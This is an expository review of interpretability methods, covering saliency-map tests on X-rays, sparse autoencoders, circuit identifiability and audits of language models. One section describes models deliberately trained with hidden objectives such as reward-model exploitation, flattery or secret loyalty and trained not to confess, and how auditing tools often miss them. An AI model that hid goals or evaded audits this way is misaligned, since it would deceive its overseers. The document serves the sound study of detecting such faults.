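Some of the researchers behind the weight-randomisation test later studied whether explanations help when nobody knows what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag "MGH" to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

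They checked that each model had taken the bait. If $j$ is the class that goes with the cue, a model's reliance on it is

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(\text{prediction with cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without cue} \neq j\big)$$

The researchers called a model faulty if this probability was above 0.85, meaning that adding the tag nearly always changed the answer to "pre-puberty". In a normal model, this probability was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

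They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against a map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against the same tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
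| Faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it. But the second row is nearly as high, so they also tend to highlight the tag when the model ignores it. Someone who saw a bright tag on a heatmap could easily reject a sound model. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

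The last row represents a user who has never seen a tagged image. Guided backpropagation produced similar maps for faulty and normal models, so it would give no warning. The other methods are harder to judge because their maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods would not alert the user either, because the user has only one model's map and nothing to compare it with. That seems right, although the SSIM scores alone don't prove it. Two sound networks can also give quite different maps, as they did in repeatability tests on chest X-rays, so the study should also have compared normal models with each other.

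*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly contradicts the study. Using a measure from information theory, it found that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a planted cue, but often in a form people cannot perceive. If so, software might detect faults from heatmaps that look normal to a doctor.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible misleading cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

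| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the faulty model a 3, the middle of the scale, which was one point lower than the rating from people who saw only its predictions. The heatmaps seem to have made them warier of the model, but not enough to reject it. Only the group that had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to something the user specifies with example images, such as a hospital tag, so a user who has never thought of the tag will not ask for its score.

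The participants were judging dog photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how well radiologists would do with X-rays. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (*Right for the Wrong Reason*, 2023) added shortcuts to chest X-rays but didn't test people. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. When every positive image contained the shortcut, the classifiers reached an almost perfect AUROC on test images with the same shortcut, so the score didn't reveal the fault.

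Sun and colleagues then measured how much of the cue fell within the top 10% of each heatmap, using only images in which the cue had changed the prediction. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier had learned the shortcut, and gradient-based methods did poorly overall. SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of the image contributes to the prediction, was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the vertical lines. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to base its predictions on its own maps, had the best balance. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are both suitable for finding shortcuts. Their results support this for a visible cue whose location the tester knows. Finding such a cue is easier than the task Adebayo and colleagues gave their uninformed group.

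In a hospital, an unsuspected fault may be a wrong answer about one patient. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps could flag such errors. They trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each prediction, they calculated how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest, then checked whether this measure separated correct positive findings from false ones. The table gives the AUROC for the convolutional network, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The margin is the distance between the network's score and its cutoff for a positive finding.

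| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap concentration | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Adding the heatmap to an error detector based on the model's confidence never improved it by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common at NIH when the model was wrong, but in Hanoi they were more common when it was right, so a rule learned at one site was misleading at the other. A radiologist might notice more in a map than this one number captures, but a hospital that wants an automatic warning would do better to use the model's confidence, which is already available.

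### Language models with planted faults

The counterpart for language models is the auditing game, in which investigators search a model for a fault planted by someone else. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

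This result is better than any heatmap study has achieved with uninformed users, but it comes from only one model and four teams. The successful teams also had several advantages at once. A team that can search the training data may find the objective described there, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later tested the tools separately in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in each configuration it got one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

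| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They rely on another language model to generate varied prompts, and without it they were no better than ordinary chat. SAEs provided little benefit on any kind of target. Activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, did better. But on the targets where internal tools helped most, they beat ordinary chat on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports no clear gains from giving them to auditing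 agents.

Internal tools sometimes surfaced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent might neglect the tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. This resembles the finding that people can overlook information about a shortcut in a heatmap. A stronger agent might make better use of the same tools, so these success rates reflect the agent's skill as much as the usefulness of SAEs.

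The best tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On models trained on example conversations, its gains were modest, and they largely disappeared when the researchers used the stronger of two methods to train the models against confessing.

Some of these audits may mainly measure how readily a model states its own faults. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical tasks and found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model put its bias into words and how often an auditor without internal tools found it. *Pando* (2026) therefore varied whether the models explained their decisions honestly, dishonestly or not at all. When the explanations were honest, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal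 method. Internal access helped only when a tool isolated the features behind the decision, and most tools did not. The main exception was gradient-based attribution, which is closely related to the gradient heatmap.

### SAEs against simpler tools

An auditing agent may be a poor test of SAEs because it may use them badly, but SAEs also have a mixed record on narrower tasks with a clear right answer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on SAE features and compared them with probes on the original activations. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers also used SAEs to find misleading cues in datasets, and simple methods without SAEs did about as well.

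The choice of baseline explains some of the more favourable results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies. One favourable study compared SAE classifiers with a probe that used only the last token's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the probe activations from all the tokens, much of the SAE's apparent advantage disappeared.

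Simple methods can also steer models better than SAEs. In one test, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language by adding the average difference between activations for different languages to the model's activations. This scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two versions worked on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

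*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that predict, from a model's activations, whether an AI agent is about to use a tool and how risky that would be. The probe on raw activations predicted better than the one on SAE features, but the researchers kept the SAE version too because a person can inspect the features that triggered a warning.

Comparisons with probes are also somewhat unfair to SAEs for finding unsuspected faults. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the fault, so someone must already suspect it. An SAE learns its dictionary without being told what to look for, so an investigator might come across a feature for something unexpected. This seems to be the best argument for using SAEs in auditing, and the hidden-objective game gives it some support. In AuditBench, however, the agent didn't know which behaviour to look for either, and the SAE still helped very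 little.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose an audit finds nothing. Let $p$ be the chance that the model had a fault to begin with, $s$ the chance that the audit would detect it, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a sound model. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In an illustrative case, $p = 10\%$ of models have a fault, and an audit wrongly flags $f = 5\%$ of sound models. These numbers are not estimates for any real model. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a fault and 900 do not. The audit detects half of the faulty models, so it misses 50. It also clears 855 of the sound models. So 50 of the 905 models with clean results, or 5.5%, are faulty.

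| Detection rate $s$ | Chance of a fault after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 10% |

In the last row the audit raises the alarm equally often for faulty and sound models, so a clean result tells us nothing.

AuditBench's success rates may overstate $s$, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent knows there is one to find. An agent that didn't know whether there was a fault might give up sooner, or raise alarms about harmless quirks. If $s$ were the best overall success rate, 58%, a clean search would lower the risk from 10% to 4.7%. The benchmark gives no estimate of $f$, because the agent always makes ten guesses and so never reports a clean result.

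An even bigger problem is that $s$ varies with the kind of fault. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, usually by briefly training the model further on a narrow topic, which can leave traces that interpretability tools detect. A fault that arises by accident over the whole of training may leave no such traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted behaviours vary considerably with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to naturally arising behaviours. Developers who audit a model before releasing it face the same uncertainty.

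Suppose that half of the possible faults resemble the planted ones, and that the audit detects 90% of these but only 5% of the rest. A clean search then lowers the overall risk from 10% to 5.8%, and about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the unfamiliar faults. Someone who assumed the benchmark's 90% detection rate held for all faults would put the risk at 1.2%, almost five times too low.

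More audits help only if they miss different faults. Three independent audits that each detect half of all faults, with the same 5% false alarm rate, would lower the risk to about 1.6%. If all three miss the same half, adding more audits like them won't reveal a fault in that half. Tools that rely on the same SAE, or on prompting the model to describe itself, may well miss the same faults.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

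The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposes using a model's weights and a description of its inputs to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically, instead of searching for particular faults. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that the method should work even if nobody has ever seen the model fail.

Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding rare failures. If a model fails with probability $q$ on each input, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ independent tests is $(1-q)^N$. To be 95% confident that $q$ is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure, and the test inputs would have to resemble those the model receives in use.

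A toy case shows how a calculation could do better. Suppose a model fails whenever a weighted sum of its inputs, $w \cdot x$, is greater than 5, where each input is independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights have length $\lVert w \rVert = 1$. The sum then follows a standard normal distribution, so

$$P(w \cdot x > 5) = 1 - \Phi(5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The failure happens about once in 3.5 million inputs, and we can work that out from the weights without running the model at all. A real network has many layers of such sums with nonlinear steps between them, and no simple formula gives the answer.

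ARC's rule for such estimates is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole model or in its parts. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, we may not assume that they are correlated on others. Auditors break this rule when they apply a detection rate measured on planted faults to unknown faults.

So far, one of the main results concerns simple networks with random weights. For a wide network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output,

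$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[f_\theta(x)\big]$$

from the weights, and it needs less computation than running the network on many random inputs. The error is at most $\varepsilon$ on average over random choices of the weights.

This is a long way from a safety estimate for a language model. Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, so ARC hopes to detect that structure as training adds it and include it in the estimate. A chatbot's inputs are also much harder to describe than random noise, and ARC still needs a mathematical definition of good and bad outcomes. An estimate that could be off by 0.001 is too imprecise for a failure that happens once in a million inputs.

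ARC also wants to train models to make the estimated risk small. But this training might produce weights for which the estimate is low and the real risk is not. Winer says the estimator must hold up against such exploitation, and presents the whole plan as something ARC hopes to achieve.

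## Different explanations of the same behaviour

Even after an investigator finds a fault in a model, several incompatible explanations of it may fit the evidence equally well. Two heatmaps of the same X-ray, made from the same network, can highlight different areas. In a network small enough to search exhaustively, researchers found more than 45,000 circuit explanations that all passed the same tests.

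### Why the evidence may fit several explanations

An explanation is identifiable if the available observations rule out every other explanation. Suppose you know only that two numbers add up to 10. They could be 7 and 3, or 6 and 4, so they are not identifiable. If you then learn that they differ by 4, they have to be 7 and 3. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues borrowed the term from statistics and asked whether the usual tests of a circuit leave only one explanation.

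Underspecification means the training data leave open which mechanism a model should learn. Suppose every X-ray of pneumonia in the training set has both a shadow on the lung and a hospital's marker, and no other X-ray has either. A network that relies on the shadow and one that relies on the marker will score equally well. Their predictions would differ on an X-ray with the marker but no shadow.

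An output is overdetermined when more than one mechanism in the model is enough to produce it. In the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, one route to "Austin" went through "Texas" and another went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". If each route were strong enough by itself, a researcher who removed one would see no change in the answer and might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use it. More data would not identify one route as the real one, because the model would be using both.

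### Heatmaps that disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists who use explanation methods, and 84% had come across methods that disagreed in their day-to-day work. Methods can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, suppose a model takes two pixels as input and computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$. For the image $x = (1, 3)$, the gradient map is $(3, 1)$, so the first pixel looks three times as important as the second. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives $(1.5, 1.5)$, so they look equally important. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, while integrated gradients divides the rise in the output from 0 to 3 between the pixels. Asking which pixel matters more is therefore ambiguous unless the question specifies which of these is meant.

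*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. This might make the networks easier to explain. But agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, since two edge detectors would also agree, and their output depends only on the image.

Even a single method can give different maps for nearly identical images. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which a small ReLU network can compute.

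| Image | Output | Gradient map | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.00) |

The two images look identical and produce the same output, but all the credit moves from one pixel to the other. Large networks have many such switching points. In 2019, teams led by Amirata Ghorbani and Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski both showed that small changes to an image can greatly alter a real network's heatmap without changing its prediction. A team led by Jiajin Zhang reported similar fragility in radiology models in 2024.

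In the two-pixel model, the maps are arguably faithful, because the output depends on a different pixel in each image. An unstable map is therefore not always wrong. But it is a poor guide to how the network diagnoses pneumonia in general, and a doctor with only one scan can't tell how easily the map would change.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about a model, however carefully someone reads the scores. The theorem covers any method with two properties. The first is completeness, the summing rule that integrated gradients obeys. If $\Phi_j$ is the score of input $j$, then

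$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X)$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be one image or a whole collection. The second is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then each input must get the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A user wants to know how the output changes when pixel $j$ moves up or down by at most $\delta$. The two candidate behaviours might be "the output rises with the pixel" and "the output falls". The theorem makes two assumptions:

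- The baseline includes values of the pixel outside the range that the user is asking about. An all-black baseline normally does.
- The possible models include ones that follow either candidate behaviour within that range and consist of a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

The user looks at the scores and picks one of the candidates, perhaps with some randomness. Let Spec be the worst-case chance of being right when the first candidate is true, and Sens the worst-case chance when the second is true. Then

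$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. So if the user has to be prepared for any model in the class, the scores are no better than guessing.

A model with one pixel shows why. The table gives the outputs of two models, which follow straight lines between the listed values.

| Pixel value | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
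| Model A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the pixel's value is 5 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the score to be $f(5) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. But making the pixel brighter raises A's output and lowers B's. If a user who sees a score of 1 answers "rises" with probability $p$, they are right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1 - p$, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Linearity allows the same construction with many pixels, because a model can depend on just one of them.

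The plain gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it gives the right answer here. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can always show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a pixel, while integrated gradients and SHAP can fail even then. This result complicates the usual argument for integrated gradients, that it obeys sensible rules that the gradient breaks.

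The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce networks like these. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a simple family of one-input models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time for some baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at telling both whether to raise or lower an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. The gradient and other local methods could do better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

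The image result is less damaging than it sounds because it comes from tests of individual pixels. Doctors look at regions, and changing one pixel hardly affects most networks. However, the theorem also extends to groups of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. Whether a good explanation exists can therefore depend on whether inputs are scored individually or in groups.

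Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first, then answering it by running the model many times on altered inputs, much as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

### Thousands of circuits in a tiny network

Circuit researchers usually write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there were only one. Méloux and colleagues tested that assumption by training networks small enough to list the possible circuits. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on.

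They tried two ways of explaining the network. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They removed every neuron and connection outside a candidate circuit and kept the candidate if it still computed XOR perfectly. Then they labelled each remaining neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and required the labels to fit the activations consistently from layer to layer.

In the second, they started from an algorithm for XOR and looked for neurons that carried out its steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, patched in the chosen neuron's activation from a run on another input, and made the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The score is the share of input pairs for which the algorithm and the network then gave the same output:

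$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{algorithm's output} = \text{network's output}\big]$$

Here $b$ is the original input, $s$ is the input that supplies the swapped value, and $N$ is the number of possible inputs. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of $b$ and $s$. A perfect match scores 1 on every step of the algorithm.

| Search | What passed | Number |
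|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Circuit first | Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 |
| Algorithm first | Perfect placements of two candidate algorithms | 159 |

The result of the algorithm-first search is the most relevant to the comparison with heatmaps. Researchers often defend circuits on the grounds that they can intervene on them, but here both algorithms achieved perfect intervention scores, each in several places.

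The totals exaggerate how many different explanations there are. In another network of the same design, two of the algorithms that passed were "at least one input is on, but not both" and "neither both nor none". These are the same idea in different words, matched to the same neurons with "on" and "off" swapped.

Some interpretations also differ only in cases that never arise. In one circuit, neuron $P$ is on unless both inputs are on, and neuron $Q$ is on only when both inputs are off. A later neuron can be interpreted as computing "$P$ or $Q$" or as simply copying $P$. These interpretations disagree only when $P$ is off and $Q$ is on, which would require the inputs to be both on and both off. No input could distinguish them, though someone could force that combination by changing the activations directly.

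Merging such near-duplicates would shrink the totals a lot, but more than one explanation would remain because the 85 circuits differ in which neurons or connections they use. Méloux and colleagues found that favouring simpler, sparser explanations did not single one out either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

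Training a network to compute more logic functions at once reduced the number of valid explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope for explaining language models, which learn a huge number of tasks. Another reason for hope is that an explanation of XOR can be checked against only four inputs, whereas a circuit in a language model has to fit far more text. But a language model also has vastly more possible circuits, and nobody can count them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

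If many explanations pass, which one researchers report may depend on details such as the prompts they used or where the search started. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by several of the same researchers, links this lack of identifiability to high variance, false discoveries and findings that do not generalise. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and stating its uncertainty. For a circuit, researchers could repeat the search on different samples of prompts and report which parts keep appearing.

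### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

SAEs add another source of variation because their training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the overall match as close as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both paired with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

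The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per SAE, but only 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some features would remain unique however many SAEs they trained.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on automatic grading. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the first feature existed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features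 the model uses.

Overlap depends heavily on the kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE under a looser matching rule, compared several designs on GPT-2. The table shows three designs with a similar number of active features.

| Design | Explained variance | Features that almost always reappear | Features that almost never reappear |
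|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps a fixed number of the strongest features) | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Of the three SAEs, the one with the most reproducible features reconstructs the activations worst, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction would favour the least reproducible one. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK design's features still almost never reappeared after ten billion tokens.

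These unstable features matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, and this still harmed the predictions less. The unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words. 39% of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

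Part of the instability has a geometric explanation. One person can describe positions on a map by distances north and east, and another by distances northeast and northwest. Both can describe every position, so the positions alone don't determine which to use. To test whether SAEs behave like this, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and left the other 80 unrestricted. The 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, unstable features from different SAEs covered much the same region, even when the individual directions did not match.

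This is better than pure randomness because the region is reproducible and researchers could study it as a whole. They could also pool features from several SAEs and keep the ones that recur, which Gerasimov and colleagues did without losing reconstruction quality. But keeping only recurring features could discard rare ones that matter to an auditor. An audit that finds no suspicious feature in one SAE might also have found one in an SAE trained with a different seed.

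### Whether there has to be one explanation

Several explanations of the same behaviour can be useful for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. They accept that one could judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the model, without asking whether it is the only one.

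Having several explanations of the same behaviour seems fine for many practical jobs. If two circuits both show that blanking out a hospital's marker will change the diagnosis, an engineer can fix the fault without choosing between them. It works less well for assurance, because a language model can't be tested on every input the way XOR can be tested on all four of its inputs. Two accounts of the model may agree on every prompt researchers have tried and disagree on a new one. A safety argument therefore has to cover the rival explanations that fit the same evidence, or give reasons for excluding them.

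### Individual neurons

Another reply is that researchers should study neurons instead of SAE features. Neurons are part of the model, so two teams studying the same model start from the same ones, whereas two SAEs may give them different features. Neurons had seemed difficult to use because they appeared to mix unrelated concepts, but in October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most of them do not.

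Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates, from early audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from a neuron's original job broadening. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. This caveat is serious because a broad enough description can make almost any group of examples count as one job.

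A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. In the model they tested, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the active parts of the network raised the prediction error by 2.9%. For the same rise in error in other models, inneratom-ai had to keep a larger share of neurons, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model down to 21.5% in the largest. A circuit for only one behaviour can be much smaller. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

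Work by Shone and Dunlap, published by Anthropic in November 2026, partly supports the case for neurons. They found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to follow a computation from one layer to the next.

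In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Training pressure on an internal detector can weaken it, whichever unit the detector uses.

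Other researchers are less convinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because one can know the main function of most neurons without knowing how billions of connections combine them.

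Using neurons would remove the variation that comes from training an SAE, but it would not make circuits identifiable. Méloux and colleagues worked with raw neurons and still found 45,543 interpretations of one small network. Researchers would also still have to choose the text they use to label a neuron, and the labels for BERT's neurons changed with that choice. The neurons might also differ if a developer retrained the same model from a different seed, much as separately trained X-ray networks often gave different heatmaps.

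Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts through several paths at once, and that researchers usually have to alter many neurons before the answer changes. Most of those neurons stand for related concepts, so people can still interpret them. But because other paths can still produce the answer, a researcher who switches off one neuron and sees no change can't conclude that the model wasn't using that neuron.

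## Testing an explanation by changing the model or its input

The best reason to expect circuits to do better than heatmaps is that researchers can intervene on circuits. If a few components produce an answer, the model should still give that answer when researchers switch off everything else. Researchers have long tested heatmaps in a similar way, by deleting the highlighted pixels. In both cases, the result depends heavily on what they substitute for the part they remove.

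### Deleting the pixels that a heatmap highlights

If a heatmap correctly shows which pixels a network relies on, deleting the pixels it marks brightest should lower the network's score more than deleting others. But an image can't have missing pixels, so testers "delete" them by painting over them. Suppose a tester paints a grey square over the shadow in a chest X-ray and the pneumonia score falls. The score may have fallen because the network relied on the shadow, or because the training images contained no such squares and the square itself disrupted the prediction.

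Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They used ResNet-50, a common image network, which classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

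Their remedy was to remove and retrain, or ROAR. For an image $x$, let the mask $M$ be 1 for the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and 0 elsewhere. The altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot \bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average colour and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Hooker and colleagues altered every training and test image in this way, trained five new networks and measured their accuracy. The better the heatmap, the further accuracy should fall.

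On all three photograph datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than picking pixels at random. SmoothGrad was no better, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other takes the variance of the maps.

However, retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's marker, and a faithful heatmap highlights the marker. A new network trained without the marker could learn to use the lungs instead and be just as accurate, so the faithful map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every source of the same information is removed.

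The ROAR paper's artificial example shows a related problem. A linear model received 16 inputs that shared a source of noise, and only four of them held information about the label. Deleting the 12 uninformative inputs without retraining quickly lowered accuracy, which the paper treats as a false alarm. But the model was using those inputs, because they reveal the shared noise and let it subtract that noise from the other four. Retraining made the deletion harmless because a new model could cancel the noise in another way. ROAR therefore measures which inputs are useful for the task, and these may differ from the inputs the original model used.

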